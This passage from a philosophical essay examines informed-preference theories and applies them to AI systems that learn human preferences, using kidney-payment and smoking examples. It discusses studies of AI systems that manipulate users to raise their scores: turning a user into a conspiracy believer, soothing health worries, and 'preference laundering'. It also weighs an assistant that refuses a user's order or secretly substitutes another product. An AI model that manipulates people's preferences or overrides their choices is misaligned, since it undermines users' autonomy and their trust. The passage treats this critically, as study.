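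The last condition goes beyond factual knowledge. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalises this by saying that Steve hurts people. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as what Fred really wants, because Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody.

The four standards can give different verdicts on the same objection:

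| Standard | Ben's objection to payment is a mistake if |
|---|---|
| Harsanyi | it depends on a false belief, careless reasoning or an emotion that prevents clear thought |
| Brandt | it fades when he repeatedly and vividly pictures the facts |
| Railton | a fully informed Ben would want the actual Ben not to have it |
| Yudkowsky | he would drop it if he knew more, thought longer and were more the person he wishes to be |

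If the films wear down Ben's repugnance, that repugnance fails Brandt's test but may still pass Harsanyi's. None of the four tests shows whether a value is terminal. Ann's fear of exploitation could pass all of them in a country where payment does exploit donors, and her objection to payment would still be instrumental.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Kurt Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, says that theories of this kind require the informed person to fully grasp, in imagination as well as intellect, the various ways her life could go. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that no single person could do this, because some lives depend on not knowing about others. One of his examples is an Amish woman who doesn't know what other options her society offers. An adviser who remembers life in a big city can't find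 out what her life is like from the inside, and a written description of it would leave out much of what matters.

The adviser could live the lives one after another, but then each would affect the adviser's experience of the next. For a smaller-scale example, suppose Ben spends a month with a patient on dialysis and then a month with a man who sold a kidney to pay a debt. He may end up more hostile to payment than if he had met them in the opposite order, although he would have learned the same facts. Ben's fully informed view could therefore depend on the order in which he learned those facts.

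Sobel considered letting the adviser forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. He doubted that anyone would judge soundly after such a shock. He also worried that an adviser with vastly greater powers might see an ordinary life as we see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

Rosati objects that even if a fully informed Ben existed, the real Ben could ask why he should listen to someone whom all that experience had turned into a different person. She argued that these theories identify people with their present motives, while people may also have ideals that conflict with those motives. Gerald Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the ideals can count as part of the person's motivational system. If Ben wants to be someone who never puts a price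 on the body, his adviser has to start from that too. This seems a fair reply, though an ideal may rest on a false belief and need correcting.

These objections are strongest against the ambition to find the best life for someone, and much weaker against small corrections. Ron needs one medical fact and Ann needs one estimate of risk, and neither has to experience another life, such as an Amish farmer's, to get it. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction between short, medium and long distances. The person would readily agree with a short-distance conclusion once someone explained it, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. He also uses the term "spread" for cases where a prediction of what someone would want depends on chance or on choices they haven't made yet, as with the two Bens. Where spread is high, Yudkowsky thinks the AI should leave options open, and should need much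 stronger grounds for steering people towards something than for warning them off it.

So a practical test is to vary the order in which people learn the facts. If they reach the same verdict each time, it is a better candidate for an informed preference. If the verdict changes with the order, a learner that outputs only one of the verdicts is in effect making the choice for them.

### Commitments that weighing would damage

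An adviser who compares lives also has to compare the goods in them, and some commitments may rule that out. Tetlock and colleagues build on an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz (1986), which they call constitutive incommensurability and summarize as "To compare is to destroy." Shoppers can compare apples and oranges without shame, but part of being someone's friend is refusing to put the friendship on the same scale as money. Anyone who works out a price for a friend, or for loyalty to their country, is disqualified as a friend or a loyal citizen, like the mother who prices her child.

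If this is right, a trade-off test changes what it measures. A refusal to name a price doesn't conceal some enormous number, because the refusal is part of the commitment. And if a researcher presses someone for an hour until they name a sum, the sum may describe only what remains of the commitment after an hour of pressing. (The finding that people feel tainted by merely considering such trades fits this view but doesn't prove it.)

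Information tests are less damaging because people can take them without weighing anything. A woman who learns that her friend has been stealing from her can end the friendship without asking herself what it was worth in dollars. Her loyalty depended on a belief about her friend, and correcting that belief was not an attempt to buy her off. Likewise, a researcher can tell Ben how often paying donors exploits them without asking how many transplants would change his mind.

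The idea fits relationships best, because there the person has a role to lose. It is less clear what role Ben would lose by weighing a stranger's kidney sale against a stranger's life. Parents also often make trade-offs, such as taking a job that pays for a better school but leaves less time with their children, and nobody thinks they have stopped being parents. Raz's defenders can reply that only explicit pricing makes someone lose the role, but then the commitment looks more like a rule about how to think and talk than a limit on what people will give up.

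Informed preference can also allow for such commitments, because Railton's adviser can do the weighing and still want the real person not to. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, R. M. Hare uses the utilitarian case for firm rules to argue that children should learn good principles thoroughly, even though as adults they will sometimes be unable to contemplate breaking one in the rare case where they should. An adviser who agreed with Hare might leave Ben's refusal alone, but would do so because the refusal is useful, which is not why Ben refuses.

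### When the learner supplies the information

Railton noticed that giving someone the knowledge to form an informed preference may change their psychology, and with it the preference. He compares this to other measurements that disturb what they measure, and thinks it calls for caution but not scepticism. In his theory, Lonnie's interest in clear fluids consists of facts about Lonnie and his situation, including his dehydration, and a doctor could check much of this without asking Lonnie-Plus anything. There is no comparable test for Ben's objection to payment, so if a conversation alters the objection, there may be nothing left to check the new answer against.

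The problem gets worse when the party supplying the information also benefits from the answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose way of scoring outcomes can change, partly because of what an AI system does. In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates the idea and scores it at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he scores each further one at +100. The sum of the scores he gives at the time is positive by the third showing, so a system that maximizes this sum turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

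The obvious repairs have problems too. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system, including these:

| The system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | It changes him into someone easier to please |
| Bob as he was at the start | If he started as a believer, it keeps him one, even if he begins to have doubts |
| Bob as he is at the end | It may do anything to him that he approves of afterwards |
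| One privileged version of Bob | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it can still change him into someone else |
| Every version of Bob at once | Often the only thing that all of them accept is for the system to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in the fourth row. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how serving one version of a person can produce another. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate it if he lived as one, so an assistant that helped him achieve the ambition would turn him into someone who wished it hadn't.

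They also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence we would welcome. If the system shows someone a sound study instead of conspiracy theories, and the person hates the idea at first but is glad of it afterwards, the scores could be identical, so the scores alone can't distinguish education from manipulation.

One reason is that their model puts beliefs, preferences and emotions into a single "cognitive state", so correcting Ann's estimate of the risk and wearing down Ben's objection count as the same kind of change. The last rule in the table would forbid the kidney scheme even for Ann alone, because it gives her misinformed self a veto. That self scores the scheme at −3, although Ann scores it at +4 once she knows the true risk.

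In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran (2026) model a person's beliefs separately from their preferences. Both change over time, as does the state of the world, in response to what the AI does and how designers have set up the interaction. Showing Ann the study changes her beliefs, while talking Ben round changes his preferences, so a designer could in principle allow the first and limit the second. Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing people, and that a rule that mostly recommends doing nothing is little use.

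This is the right distinction, but Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch, not a working system. Beliefs and preferences are both hidden in their model, so the system has to infer them from what people do and say, which brings back the problem of telling Ann from Ben. One of their proposed limits is that people should endorse the outcome afterwards. A system that had talked Ben out of his objection would easily meet that condition, so preventing this would depend mostly on their other limits, which concern manipulation.

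Influence can also hide a learner's mistakes. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, warns that when a system influences behaviour, that behaviour enters its data and reinforces its original assumptions. Suppose a learner wrongly concludes that Ann objects to payment in itself, and sends her articles on why bodies are not for sale. If the articles persuade her, the learner's view becomes true, and a later information test would confirm it because better news about exploitation would no longer change her vote.

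*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a deliberate version, which it calls preference laundering. Over a long period, a system shifts what users want towards what suits the system, and then serves the changed wants. This is plausible, since conversations with chatbots have shifted people's moral judgments, with effects lasting at least two weeks.

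*Responsible Personalisation* suggests that influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. The first condition is harder to check than the other two because the learner is still inferring the user's goals. Developers could reduce the risk by having someone other than the learner choose the information, and by varying its order. It would also help to ask people for factual estimates before and after they see the information.

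### The smoker who thinks smoking is harmless

De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI system should do for a person who smokes only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health. Suppose such a man asks his AI assistant to order cigarettes. In invented figures, he values the pleasure of smoking at +3 and a serious illness at −100. He thinks smoking adds one percentage point to his risk of illness, which gives it an expected value of 3 − 1 = +2. If it really adds 20 points, the expected value is 3 − 20 = −17.

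The assistant could order the cigarettes. The best argument for this is that it may have misread him. He says smoking is harmless, but people often give convenient reasons, and perhaps he enjoys it so much that he would put the pleasure at +30. Smoking would then still score +10 at the true risk, and he would go on smoking with full information. His past orders are consistent with either explanation. People also have a long history of overruling others for their own good. Yudkowsky, despite his proposal for a far more powerful AI, thinks that among humans "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter. But this smoker hasn't heard the argument, and an assistant that knows the risk and orders the cigarettes without telling him is acting like someone who knowingly gives Fred the empty box.

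The assistant could instead act on the smoker's informed preference, by refusing to order cigarettes or by sending nicotine patches. This is most convincing when the goal is obvious, the mistake is dangerous and there is no time to explain. If Ron is delirious and demands the wrong medicine, his doctor should give him the right one. Yudkowsky adds an argument based on power. If a genie warns Fred that his wish would be fatal, then grants it when he gets annoyed, it has not helped him, and Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting him. But an ordinary assistant with a grocery account has much less power than a genie, and the smoker has plenty of time to hear the facts.

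Acting on an informed preference also requires knowing the person well. Harsanyi points out that most people would be better off without an addictive drug, but a patient dying in great pain may reasonably want to keep taking it. Sigmund Freud, in the same position, refused strong painkillers because he preferred to think clearly. A system that relied on what informed people usually want would have misjudged one of them.

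The third policy is to tell the man the risk and let him decide. His choice can reveal which smoker he is, which his orders could not. If he values the pleasure at +3, he should want to stop, and if he values it at +30, he should carry on. But telling people things can also influence them. An assistant could frighten the second smoker into quitting with pictures of diseased lungs, or soothe the first with a story about a grandfather who smoked until he was 95. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to soothe a user's worries about her health because it scores better when she is content.

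Information doesn't help everyone. Harsanyi's example is Jack, a heavy smoker who knows the risks, has decided to quit and has asked a doctor for help, but still lights up when the urge comes. Harsanyi thinks Jack's real preference is to quit. If Jack had asked his assistant in advance to refuse him cigarettes, refusing would serve a preference he had stated. But if he later withdrew the request, neither his knowledge of the risks nor his stated wishes would show whether he had reconsidered or given in to the urge.

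When an adult orders cigarettes, the best default is probably to tell him the risk once, plainly, and then do as he asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a reason that doesn't require working out his true preferences. They argue that people's preferences change too much to guide a general-purpose assistant, which should instead meet standards for a good assistant agreed on by the people it affects. Most of us would expect a good human assistant to mention the risk, and would object to one who kept bringing it up or secretly cancelled the order.

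Kidney payments are harder because the decision affects other people. If Ann won't read the study, patients may die because of her false belief. That is a reason to try harder to inform her, but a government that recorded her vote as a yes would be counting a vote she never cast. For Ben, the three policies give the same result. He knows the risk, so his stated preference is already his informed one, and telling him again would change nothing. An assistant that kept producing new arguments until he gave in would not be following any of the policies.
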